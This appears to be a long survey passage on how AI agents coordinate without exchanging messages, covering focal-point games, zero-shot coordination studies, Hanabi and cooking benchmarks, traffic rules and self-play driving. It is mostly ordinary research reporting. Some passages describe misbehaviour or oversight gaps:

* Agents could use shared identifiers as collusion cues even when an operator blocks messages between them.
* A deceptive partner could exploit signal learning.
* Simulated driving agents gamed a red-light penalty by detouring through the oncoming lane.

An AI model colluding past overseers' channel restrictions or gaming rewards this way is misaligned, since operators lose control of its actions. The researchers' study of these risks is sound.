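In the most direct comparison of matching and splitting, Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 models to answer open-ended questions, such as naming a letter or a city. One group only had to give a valid answer, another had an incentive to match a partner, and a third had an incentive to differ from one. Copies of the same model matched 72% of the time when they had an incentive to match, compared with 31% for people. When they had an incentive to differ, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

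The models agreed more often when rewarded for matching and less often when rewarded for differing, when they often reasoned, correctly, that they should choose something obscure. Pairing different models, or raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random), helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Even at extreme temperatures, models remained better than people at matching and worse at differing. Telling a model to write a long list of answers and then choose one at random also helped it differ.

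In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a Qwen model ten steps to take eight targets without exchanging messages. In the splitting version, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it. In the matching version, both had to choose it at the same step. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the pair completed 96.7% of the matching tasks and 40.7% of the splitting tasks. When one agent saw the same targets in reverse order, matching fell to zero and splitting rose to 94.7%. The agents had been relying on the order of the list, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with Alpha and Beta.

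Randomness can't fully solve the splitting version. If two identical agents choose independently among eight targets, their best chance of avoiding a collision is 7/8. It falls to 5/6 with six targets left, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. Their chance of avoiding collisions in all four steps is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. The ten-step limit gives them time to recover from some collisions, but not from repeatedly making the same choice.

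Yuan and colleagues then improved the prompt, telling the agents to work out whether each target needed one agent or both, order the targets, and use their own label to decide which part to take. They first tested it at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness. Agents with identical descriptions completed 0.7% of the splitting tasks. Agents called A0 and A1 completed 92.7%, and agents called Leader and Follower completed all of them. Matching stayed at 100% throughout.

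With simpler instructions, agents labeled Leader and Follower still failed every splitting task at temperature 0 because they had no rule for who should take which target. The better prompt also made the agents less dependent on list order. When their lists were in different orders, they often sorted the targets by name, and they still completed at least 92% of the matching tasks.

Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice was less effective. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time in the matching version, where the agents hardly needed them, but only about 30% of the time in the splitting version. A prompt describing focal points, which Aharon and colleagues had used, did badly in both versions and cut success at matching to 42%.

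### How newer models break ties

Some newer models look for a difference between agents without being told to. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put four copies of a model in a group and asked each whether it would participate in an activity. The group's loss was the square of the difference between the fraction who participated and ⅓, so it did best if about a third of its members took part. If each agent participated independently with probability ⅓, the average loss would be (⅓ × ⅔) / 4, or about 0.056.

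Each prompt included a long identifier unrelated to the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat it as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked well when every agent had its own random identifier, with losses between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four agents had the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups. Their losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19, worse than the 0.111 they would have had if nobody had ever participated.

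The shared identifier had accidentally become a correlation device. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the effect, but 61% and 69% of the groups were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better, and the models tested followed that number in all 768 answers. Ezaki and colleagues point out that shared identifiers could also serve as cues for collusion, though they didn't test this. An operator who blocks messages between agents but gives them all the same job number may still let them coordinate.

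In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) gave agents a tool for making random choices and let them decide whether to use it. In one task, 81 copies of a model were arranged on a grid. Each could see its six neighbours' roles and tried to choose, from three options, a role that no neighbour had. The agents could not exchange messages and had no memory or identifiers, though their neighbours' current roles gave them some information about what the others had done.

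GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models quickly removed most of the conflicts but still had between 17 and 22 after 40 rounds. No agent moved, because none could reduce the conflicts by changing only its own role. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes used the random tool to accept an extra conflict temporarily, and it reached zero conflicts in both of its runs, after 22 and 34 rounds. When Wang asked why, the model answered that a neighbour with the same role would see the same situation, and that if both stayed put, the conflict would never end.

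In another task, twelve agents travelled in opposite directions along three lanes. When a blocked GPT-6.2 Astra agent met the same situation again, it changed its answer only about one time in twenty, and on average about three of the twelve agents were stuck in each round. With the random tool, the average fell below one and a half. Blocked Claude Opus 5.5 agents changed their answer about half the time even without the tool, and they sorted themselves into one-way lanes with or without it. From one starting position, they took longer to settle with the tool, at 72 rounds compared with 49 without it. Wang ran each combination of model, tool and starting position only once, so the differences in timing could be due to chance.

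## Experiments with unfamiliar partners

Most agents in the focal-point experiments played copies of themselves. An agent that meets another company's agent can't rely on shared habits. Cooperating with a separately developed partner, without practising together first, is called zero-shot coordination. Two studies from November 2026 had seemingly conflicting results on whether language models can do it. In one, leading models failed at a game with a light bulb and two animals. In the other, newer models wrote programs that cooked meals and sorted cards with unfamiliar partners.

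### Self-play and cross-play

Suppose two developers separately train programs for a task with two roles. Program A has a part for the first role, A₁, and a part for the second, A₂. Program B has B₁ and B₂. If J(x, y) is the average total reward when x takes the first role and y the second, then:

self-play score of A = J(A₁, A₂)

cross-play score of A and B = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

A high self-play score with a low cross-play score means that each program relies on conventions that only its own two parts share.

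The difficulty of cross-play depends on the partner. Most studies pair programs from runs of one training method that differ only in their random seed. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) treats success in these pairings as necessary but not sufficient for working with unfamiliar partners. If a method's own runs can't work together, its programs are unlikely to work with anyone else's, but runs of one method may share habits that outsiders lack.

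### Other-Play

Self-play is also a way of training, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Agents trained this way coordinate well with their copies but can do poorly with other partners. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play training will settle on one of the nine more or less by accident and score 1, but a second run will probably settle on a different one. If each run is equally likely to end on any of the nine, agents from separate runs will have an average cross-play score of only 1/9, or about 0.11.

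Hengyuan Hu and colleagues used a lever game like this to explain Other-Play, the training method they introduced in 2020. Other-Play shuffles the labels of interchangeable options separately for each agent in every training game. Two agents that always pull "lever 3" will then usually pull different levers, so they earn 1/9 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that keeps its label, because no other lever pays the same. Training therefore settles on that lever in every run, and agents from separate runs earn 0.9 together, a tenth less than the best possible reward, without depending on luck.

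The designer has to tell Other-Play which options are interchangeable, which is easy for levers and hard for a kitchen full of objects. The method also needs an option that differs from the others, like the tenth lever. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game designed to show this. Two players must pick the same card out of five, and shuffling makes all five equivalent. Other-Play removes the habit of always picking green but gives the agents no other way to agree on a card. Benintendi and colleagues solved the problem by letting each agent see where its partner's attention was directed for seven steps before the final choice. That gave the best cross-play of the methods they compared, but it added a channel between the agents.

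### Off-Belief Learning and Hanabi

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use one of a few shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Because hints are scarce, good players read more into them than they literally say. "These two are red" might also mean "play the left one now", but only between players who share that convention.

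Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains agents not to read arbitrary conventions into a partner's actions. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, but assumes that both players will act well from now on. The simplest reference policy picks moves at random. In the card game Hanabi, a random player's hint still proves that two cards are red, but it gives no reason to play the left one. The trained policy can then become the reference for another round of training. Agents from later rounds read somewhat more into each action, but every run starts from the same reference policy.

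Chirra and colleagues retested the Off-Belief Learning agents from the 2021 work. The level-4 agents averaged 24.12 in self-play and 23.76 when paired with agents from other training runs (cross-play). Ordinary self-play agents averaged 24.53 in self-play but only 15.63 in cross-play. Off-Belief Learning needs a simulator that can replay imagined versions of the past, and training its successive levels takes a lot of compute. It also did less well in Yokai, a cooperative game about sorting hidden cards, where its level-4 agents scored 2.8 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play agents.

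### Training with many partners

Another approach is to expect partners to have odd habits and train an agent with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains many agents from different random seeds and saves copies of each at the beginning, middle and end of training, so the collection includes beginners as well as experts. It then trains a new agent to do well with all of them. The method relies on this collection resembling the partners the agent will meet later.

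Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, using a task much like the repair problem. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, which allows 24 possible assignments. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own team and 77 with unfamiliar partners. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to 236, because its training partners still covered too few of the possible assignments.

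Kang and colleagues got better variety among practice partners by penalising them for entering particular states, which forced each to find another way of doing the job. Their agent scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. In a simpler cooking game with 40 human players, it also scored higher than agents trained by earlier methods and bumped into the players less often. All the agents could see the whole grid or kitchen, so they could adjust when a partner headed for the same place.

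Training with more partners doesn't always make an agent more adaptable. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) used a 16-round game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Alice signals a number from 1 to 4 with one of four actions, and Bob guesses it. Bob sees the right number after each round, so he can learn Alice's code during the game. An agent trained with every version of Alice at once drifted towards one compromise strategy as the number of versions grew. Ni and colleagues got better results by grouping partners that worked well with one another, training a specialist for each group, and choosing a specialist after watching the new partner.

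### Cat and Dog

Language models can play a new game by reading its rules, without a separate training run for each game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues studied how well language models do this with unfamiliar partners. Their main example was Cat and Dog, a game from the 2021 work on Off-Belief Learning.

Alice sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is on the other side of a wall. Alice can do one of four things:

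- end the game, which pays the pair 1;
- remove the wall, which costs 5 and lets Bob see the animal;
- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost;
- leave the light off, at no cost.

Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob either guesses the animal or gives up. A right guess scores 10 for the pair, a wrong guess loses 10, and giving up scores 0.5.

If both players know that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, or both know the opposite code, they get 10 every time. Without an agreement, Alice has no reason to expect one code over the other, so if she signals and Bob guesses, they gain 10 half the time and lose 10 half the time, for an average of 0. Removing the wall always gives them 10 − 5 = 5. If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, signalling gives them 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 5 only when p is above 75%.

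Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost 10 points this way when they chose different focal points. As Alice, Gemini noted that neither code had an inherent advantage and that removing the wall was "very safe". It then reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog, because a light is like a warning. It didn't consider giving up.

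Some models didn't send a usable signal. When Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and a small Mistral model consistently turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. Changing "on" and "off" to red and blue lights, or translating the rules into German, changed what the models did, although the payoffs stayed the same.

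Newer models still don't reliably avoid this problem. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased how often GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall from 6% to 11%, Claude Opus 5 from 0% to 74%, and Grok 4.5 from 26% to 49%. With the older GPT-5 mini, more reasoning made results worse because it gave the model more opportunity to adopt a convention that no other agent had.

### Nine small tasks

In the same study, researchers gave nine tasks to pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents. The partners were copies, but the researchers told them to play in a way that would suit independently developed partners. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in failure, defined by a score threshold for each task (0 or less in Cat and Dog, for example). The second number in each pair of figures is the failure rate after the agents received a shared written rule, called a coordination-friendly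 definition.

| Task | What the pair has to do | Grok 4.1 Fast: without / with rule | GPT-5.2: without / with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Avoid relying on a code they never agreed | 53 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds, so they can build a code | 4 / 0 | 16 / 0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | Do the same when the sender can't see which signal each button shows | 8 / 4 | 14 / 2 |
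| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with one best plan | 23 / 5 | 10 / 18 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card, with two equally good plans and a safe option | 21 / 3 | 20 / 13 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | 14 / 30 | 10 / 10 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel with a single-file section | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Matrix Game | Pick a row and a column that meet at a good payoff | 34 / 3 | 22 / 16 |
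| Permuted Levers | Match on one of five identical levers, over ten rounds | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

Few pairs fail on Permuted Levers, but they still face a symmetry-breaking problem. A pair fails only if it never matches in ten rounds, and each match scores 1 point. If both agents choose at random until they match and then repeat that choice, they average about 6.4 points. If one agent keeps choosing the same lever while the other tries each lever in turn, they average 8, but they have to settle which agent does which. Grok pairs averaged 6.1 points and GPT-5.2 pairs 7.2.

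Models did better when the meanings of the options pointed clearly to one answer. In Hint-Guess, one player knows which card in their partner's hand is the target and must indicate it by showing a card of their own. An exact match is the obvious hint, but a player without one may have to show a card that rules out the alternatives. When four models played in mixed pairs, they always chose the hint a person would choose in three of the four kinds of situation, and did so 94% of the time in the hardest kind.

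Meaningful cues can also conflict with payoffs. In another game, one lever carried a big red arrow and a different lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Both choices are reasonable, but agents that choose differently fail to coordinate.

### Why knowing about a copy didn't help

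If a model has a "natural" code for the light, two copies should be able to use it and collect 10. The researchers told agents that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on, whatever the animal. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall around 50% of the time, down from more than 95%. As Bob, they guessed more often instead of giving up, but the agents' choices did not become more consistent.

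This contrasts with the single-round games in which Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash often coordinated perfectly. A shared habit is enough in a plain matching game, but Cat and Dog requires two different jobs to fit together. Alice has to turn an animal into a signal, and Bob has to turn that signal back into the same animal. A model that uses "on means cat" in both roles will coordinate with itself, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

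If a model uses one code with probability r in each role and the opposite code otherwise, two copies of it agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Signalling beats removing the wall only when the copies agree more than 75% of the time, which requires r to be above about 85%. Copies that favour one code 80% of the time agree only 68% of the time, so they would do better to remove the wall.

Copies of the same model also don't always match in the study's Matrix Game, the closest of the nine tasks to those single-round games. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents failed in 22% of games and Grok pairs in 34%. These agents hadn't been told they faced a copy, but the models and payoffs also differed from those in the other experiment, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of being told. In Cat and Dog, the researchers changed only that instruction, and telling agents they faced a copy worsened their performance.

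### Coordination-friendly definitions

A coordination-friendly definition is a short, general rule for coordinating that doesn't mention any particular game. Separate developers could agree to put it in their agents' prompts. In their first version, the researchers told agents to reject any action that relied on a signalling code the agents could swap for an equivalent one, or on a division of roles they could flip.

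In Cat and Dog, this rule excludes the light and leaves the wall. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played in all 16 combinations of model and role. Without the rule, the combinations' average scores ranged from −1 to 7, though each average came from only five games. With it, every combination scored exactly 5. Showing the models worked examples from other games didn't have the same effect.

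The rule lowers performance in games where agents have time to build a convention. Without it, Grok pairs averaged 95.8 out of 100 over the ten rounds of Ad-Hoc Conventions. With it, they took the safe option in every round and scored 50. In Brittle Bridge, the rule raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, partly because each agent waited for the other to go first. The task requires the agents to break symmetry by having one of them lead, but the rule forbids this because their roles could be swapped.

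The rule can also stop programs from using a good focal point. The researchers had five models write programs to play Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Without the rule, programs from different models averaged 9.5 out of 10, because nearly all of them paired the options in alphabetical and numerical order. With the rule, the average fell to 7.1, below the 8 that the safe option gives. The rule helped in Cat and Dog, where the order was ambiguous. Some programs put "on" before "off" and so matched "on" with "cat", while others treated "off" as 0 and matched that with "cat". Programs from different models averaged −0.5 without the rule and 4.5 with it.

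The researchers also used a language model to search for better rules by rewriting candidates and keeping those that improved cross-play in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting rule, about a third as long as the original, was to prefer actions that would make sense under several interpretations and avoid those that required the partner to guess one unstated reason. It worked better than the handwritten rule for Grok 4.1 Fast, including when Grok chose its own moves, although the search had used only programs.

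### Programs that cook with strangers

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models a harder job. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, had two hours to write a program that would play a game with an unknown partner. The agent could test the program against itself and revise it, but never saw a partner's program. Each run began in a fresh workspace with differently worded instructions. The finished program played without help from the language model.

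One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen but can see only part of it. The recipe changes during play. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so misunderstandings can leave a pair with a negative score. There are three types of kitchen, with two of each. In the demonstration kitchens, one cook knows the recipe and can show it by putting the first ingredient in the pot. In the button kitchens, a cook can display the recipe, which deducts 5 points. In the signal kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can convey it only through actions whose meaning the pair hasn't agreed on.

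The table shows cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method or model.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Other-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 47 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Button, simple | −55 | 4 | 137 | 134 |
| Button, ring | −12 | −9 | 150 | 130 |
| Signal, simple | −81 | −3 | 155 | 172 |
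| Signal, wide | −30 | −11 | 177 | 218 |

Other-Play's agents were competent with their own partners, scoring 121 to 175 in self-play, but had trouble with unfamiliar ones. In most kitchens, the programs by Astra and Fable scored only slightly lower with a partner from another run. Programs by different models also worked together, and pairings of Astra with Fable did best overall.

In the signal kitchens, the informed cook in one of Astra's programs puts markers on counters and watches which ingredient its partner then adds to the pot. It reuses a pattern that produced the right dish and tries another if nothing happens. One of Fable's programs starts with 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing, and updates their probabilities after deliveries. Some programs treat a signal that changes halfway through a dish as a correction.

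The programs in these pairs have no message channel, but they signal with whatever their partner can see. Three counters that can each hold a marker or stay empty give eight patterns, more than enough to choose between two recipes.

In Yokai, players look at face-down cards and move them to group the colours. In the nine-card game, with no record of cards already seen, Fable's programs scored 6.9 in cross-play and Astra's scored 6.5, while Other-Play scored 0. Pairs of people averaged 5.7, but over only 25 games, so this is a rough comparison. With sixteen cards and a perfect memory, both models' programs scored 8.0 and ordinary self-play scored 0.

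The models may have read about these games during training, so Chirra and colleagues asked them what they knew. Fable could name all six kitchens, but Astra couldn't name any and still wrote programs that beat the older methods. The programs also did well in two new kitchens, where Astra's scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain most of the result, although general knowledge of how people cook and signal may well have helped.

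### Hanabi with written conventions

People who play Hanabi together often agree on conventions first. A popular set, from a community called the H-group, specifies which card a hint refers to and whether it means "play this" or "don't discard this". It also limits hints to cards that will eventually be useful. In the earlier study, many Hanabi failures occurred because the player receiving a hint assumed this last convention and the player giving the hint did not.

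Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents a written description of the beginner level of these conventions. They then paired the resulting programs with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow the H-group's conventions. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Player | With other runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
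|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, written conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

When agents from different runs of one training method play well together, that is weak evidence that they will play well with outsiders. Self-play training that encouraged extra randomness produced agents that worked almost perfectly with one another but scored only 4.4 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Those agents had all learned the same way of playing, which differed from the bot's.

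Written conventions help most when the partner follows them too. The written conventions raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot gets with a copy of itself. They didn't improve Fable's play with the human-trained bots, where its average was slightly lower.

Having the text mattered even though the models already knew the conventions. The four models tested scored 83 to 89% when asked to explain the conventions from memory, but only 42 to 75% on worked examples, such as deciding which card a particular hint meant. The programs also had trouble tracking all the implications of a long series of hints, which is probably why they scored below the older methods in ordinary cross-play. To address this, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network through self-play and rewarded it for choosing the same moves as the program. The network kept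 the program's conventions but played better, and it scored higher than the Will-Hanabi bot did when paired with a copy of itself.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies share two authors, but they used different models, games and ways of playing. In the earlier study, models either chose each move or wrote a program in one pass. Chirra and colleagues let models test and revise their programs, so the researchers also checked how much revision contributed.

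Better models account for a good deal of the improvement. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in one pass, with no tests, beat the strongest older training method in nine of the ten environments compared, all except Hanabi. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna often did badly even after revising its programs. In the simple signal kitchen, its cross-play score fell from 26 in one pass to 8 after revision, while Astra's rose from 119 to 155.

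Revision helped too. In all 30 combinations of three models and ten environments, the revised program beat the first version the agent submitted, and in 25 of them it also beat a program written in one pass. The gain came mainly from running the program and seeing what went wrong. Having the coding tools didn't help much by itself, since the first submitted version beat the one-pass program in only eight combinations.

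But GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies, and its results suggest that the games matter as well. As Alice in Cat and Dog, it took the safe option at most 11% of the time, while its programs for the signal kitchens scored 155 and 202 in cross-play after revision. A cook who misreads a signal can lose 20 points, notice, and do better on the next dish, whereas Bob in Cat and Dog gets only one guess. Similarly, pairs of Grok agents in the earlier study averaged −0.75 in Cat and Dog but 95.8 out of 100 in a similar game that lasted ten rounds.

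More time helps only if agents use it to adapt. When different models wrote one-pass programs for the same ten-round game, the programs averaged 25 with each other, half of what the safe option would have earned. Chirra and colleagues didn't run their coding agents on Cat and Dog, so we don't know whether revision would make them choose the wall. A program tested only against itself could score 10 with the light without revealing any problem to its author.

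Chirra and colleagues told the agents to prepare for partners with different conventions, and not to treat a high self-play score as the goal. When they asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. More capable models are better at both building private conventions and avoiding them, so an operator can't assume that a capable agent will work with outsiders unless someone has asked it to.

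### Partners with no reason to lie

Both studies gave the two players the same reward, so a partner might be confused or incompetent but never gained by misleading the other. The studies therefore didn't test a deceptive partner, which is what an operator worries about most when closing a message channel. The cooking programs learn what a stranger's signals mean and change course when the stranger seems to correct them. A compromised partner could exploit this by teaching them false meanings for its signals, or by interrupting one dish after another with fake corrections. Neither study measured how much damage this would do.

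The Cat and Dog game suggests one way to limit the risk from a dishonest partner. When the wall is down, Bob can see the animal for himself and doesn't have to trust Alice. If he relies on her light signal instead, she can mislead him and lose the pair 10 points.

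## Evidence from road traffic

Drivers coordinate with strangers all day but can tell them almost nothing. Indicators, brake lights and horns are a message channel, because they are built to inform other road users, but they carry only a few fixed signals. Otherwise, drivers rely on shared rules and on watching each other move. Traffic therefore gives some idea of how much coordination is possible with very little messaging, although driverless cars can also communicate with their operators.

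### How drivers coordinate

Some road rules, such as keeping left, are arbitrary conventions that require everyone to do the same thing, and lane markings just show drivers where their side is. Other rules have to make drivers do different things, as when two cars reach a crossroads together and one must go while the other waits. "Give way to the car on your right" breaks the symmetry with a single instruction, because the two drivers are in different places. Giving way to the left would work equally well. Traffic lights also assign roles by position, and swap them regularly so that neither road waits forever.

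*Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents software that works out right of way from what a self-driving shuttle bus can observe. Pedestrians and cyclists on or near the road come first. Cars going straight on have priority over cars turning left, and cars on the main road over cars facing a yield sign. At an all-way stop, the car nearest its stop line goes first. If two cars arrive together, the software follows the rule in Ontario, Canada, and gives priority to the one on the right. It then turns each road user's priority into a number between −1 and 1, which it uses to predict how they will behave.

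The right-hand rule can also settle the order of three cars. Suppose they arrive together from the north, east and south, all going straight. The southern driver has the eastern car on the right and waits for it. The eastern driver has the northern car on the right and waits too. The northern driver has no car on the right and goes first, followed by the eastern driver and then the southern one.

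If a fourth car arrives from the west at the same moment, every driver has a car on the right and all four must wait. Each driver sees the same arrangement, so no rule that mentions only left, right and ahead can choose between them. A rule such as "the car from the north goes first" would work if everyone knew which way was north. In practice, one driver usually waves another through or edges forward until the others hold back.

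Edging forward works because movement shows what a driver intends. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Both want to cross first, and they can only change speed. Players lose points for changing speed, earn 50 for crossing first, and lose far more for colliding. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people. In the best games, one player kept a constant speed and let the other accelerate through, so it was clear early on who would cross first.

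Yang and colleagues gave five small or inexpensive language models, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, the human player's position at 6,924 moments from the recordings. Three raised the estimated risk of collision without becoming more likely to cross first. Telling the models to infer the other player's intentions didn't help, and telling them to put safety first made them too cautious.

All five models did coordinate better when given a written description of how successful pairs behaved. The instructions were to make the outcome predictable, to yield when the other player pressed ahead and press ahead when the other yielded, and to respect whoever had the advantage in position or speed. The researchers then trained small, fast programs on the same principles. In live games with people, these programs scored 43% more than pairs of people did.

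### Social laws for robots

Computer scientists proposed traffic rules for machines long before language models existed. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for every encounter, a central controller might receive more requests than it could handle, and robots that negotiated might have to do so at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested restricting the robots before deployment. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, none will need to negotiate to avoid a head-on collision.

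They tested the idea mathematically on an n × n grid. Each robot moves one square at a time towards destinations that it receives at random, and two robots on the same square have collided. The simplest law is for robots that can't sense each other at all, and it makes them all move constantly along one fixed loop through every square. The robots never collide, because they all advance together, but a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to go almost all the way round. On a 100 × 100 grid that takes 9,999 moves.

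Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can do much better. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered rules such as giving way to the right, but found that simple versions soon lead to deadlock. Their improved law lays a network of one-way roads over the grid, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. The robot that reaches a junction first has priority, and in a tie priority goes to the robot travelling along a column. This avoids the problem of the four waiting cars, because a junction of two one-way roads has only two ways in and the tie-break depends on the map rather than on what is to a robot's right. Further rules govern the blocks between the roads, where each robot follows a set circuit.

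With few enough robots on a large grid, a journey of n moves then takes at most about three times as long as on an empty grid. Much of the delay comes from a waiting period that saves the robots energy. If restarting after a stop takes little energy, a designer can drop the waiting period. Then, if a robot's first move after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as usual, its whole journey will take only about 1.5 times as long. Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that good acceleration might matter more than a sophisticated way to communicate.

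Finding a good law is harder in general. The law must be strict enough to keep agents from obstructing each other but loose enough to let them do their jobs. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it leaves every agent with a plan for getting from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The designer has to find it only once, so a slow search may be acceptable. The problem becomes manageable when an agent's state splits into a few parts, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each part.

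*Determination of Social Laws for Multiagent Mobilization* (Onn and Tennenholtz, 1997) presents an algorithm that generates traffic rules for any network that stays connected when one junction closes.

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz ask how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents but leave the question open. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that when different designers build the agents, it may be irrational for some of them to follow a particular law. A robot that ignores the one-way system can cause a collision without sending a message.

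### Driving agents trained in simulation

Agents can also learn to share the road through trial and error. The largest attempt is Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built at Apple and describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Up to 150 agents share each simulated town, and one neural network controls them all, from lorries to pedestrians. Each agent observes the positions and speeds of nearby agents but not their destinations, and it can't send messages.

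Each agent received rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions and for running red lights and stop signs. The researchers varied the size of these rewards and penalties between agents, so that some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights and a few drove against the traffic. Since an agent couldn't see which kind of driver it was facing, it had to cope with all of them.

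After 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, the agents could take turns merging, get through crowded roundabouts and clear occasional gridlock. Nobody had scripted these manoeuvres or shown the agents any human driving. In a long test with settings that favoured safety, an agent covered more than 3 million km on average between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the agents had the advantage of sharing the road only with careful copies of themselves.

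A test on recorded streets, with simpler programs driving the other cars, comes closer to cross-play. In that test, the Gigaflow agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged that the agent could have avoided only five. Most of the rest involved cars that swerved into it or scenarios that began with a collision already under way.

Agents that avoid collisions haven't necessarily learned the rules of the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller networks in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They gave the agents no reward for yielding at the line where a side road meets a main road. They then set up 63 encounters in which two cars would collide if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases,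 the opposite of what the law requires. Hiding the lines from the agents changed who yielded in only one of the 63 encounters. The agents were coordinating through something other than the right-of-way rule, so a human driver who relied on that rule could easily misjudge them.

Building a rule into the reward doesn't always make agents follow it either. The Tartu agents received a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own side of the road, and some learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Such detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined on another simulator. On the same simulator, an agent that pulled out to overtake sometimes met an oncoming car, and both braked and stayed where they were.

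The Tartu study also gives some idea of how much harm one bad driver can do without sending messages. Each agent had a randomly chosen level of concern about collisions. Drivers from the least concerned tenth were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about a fifth of all pairs would include one. The other driver's level of care made little difference.

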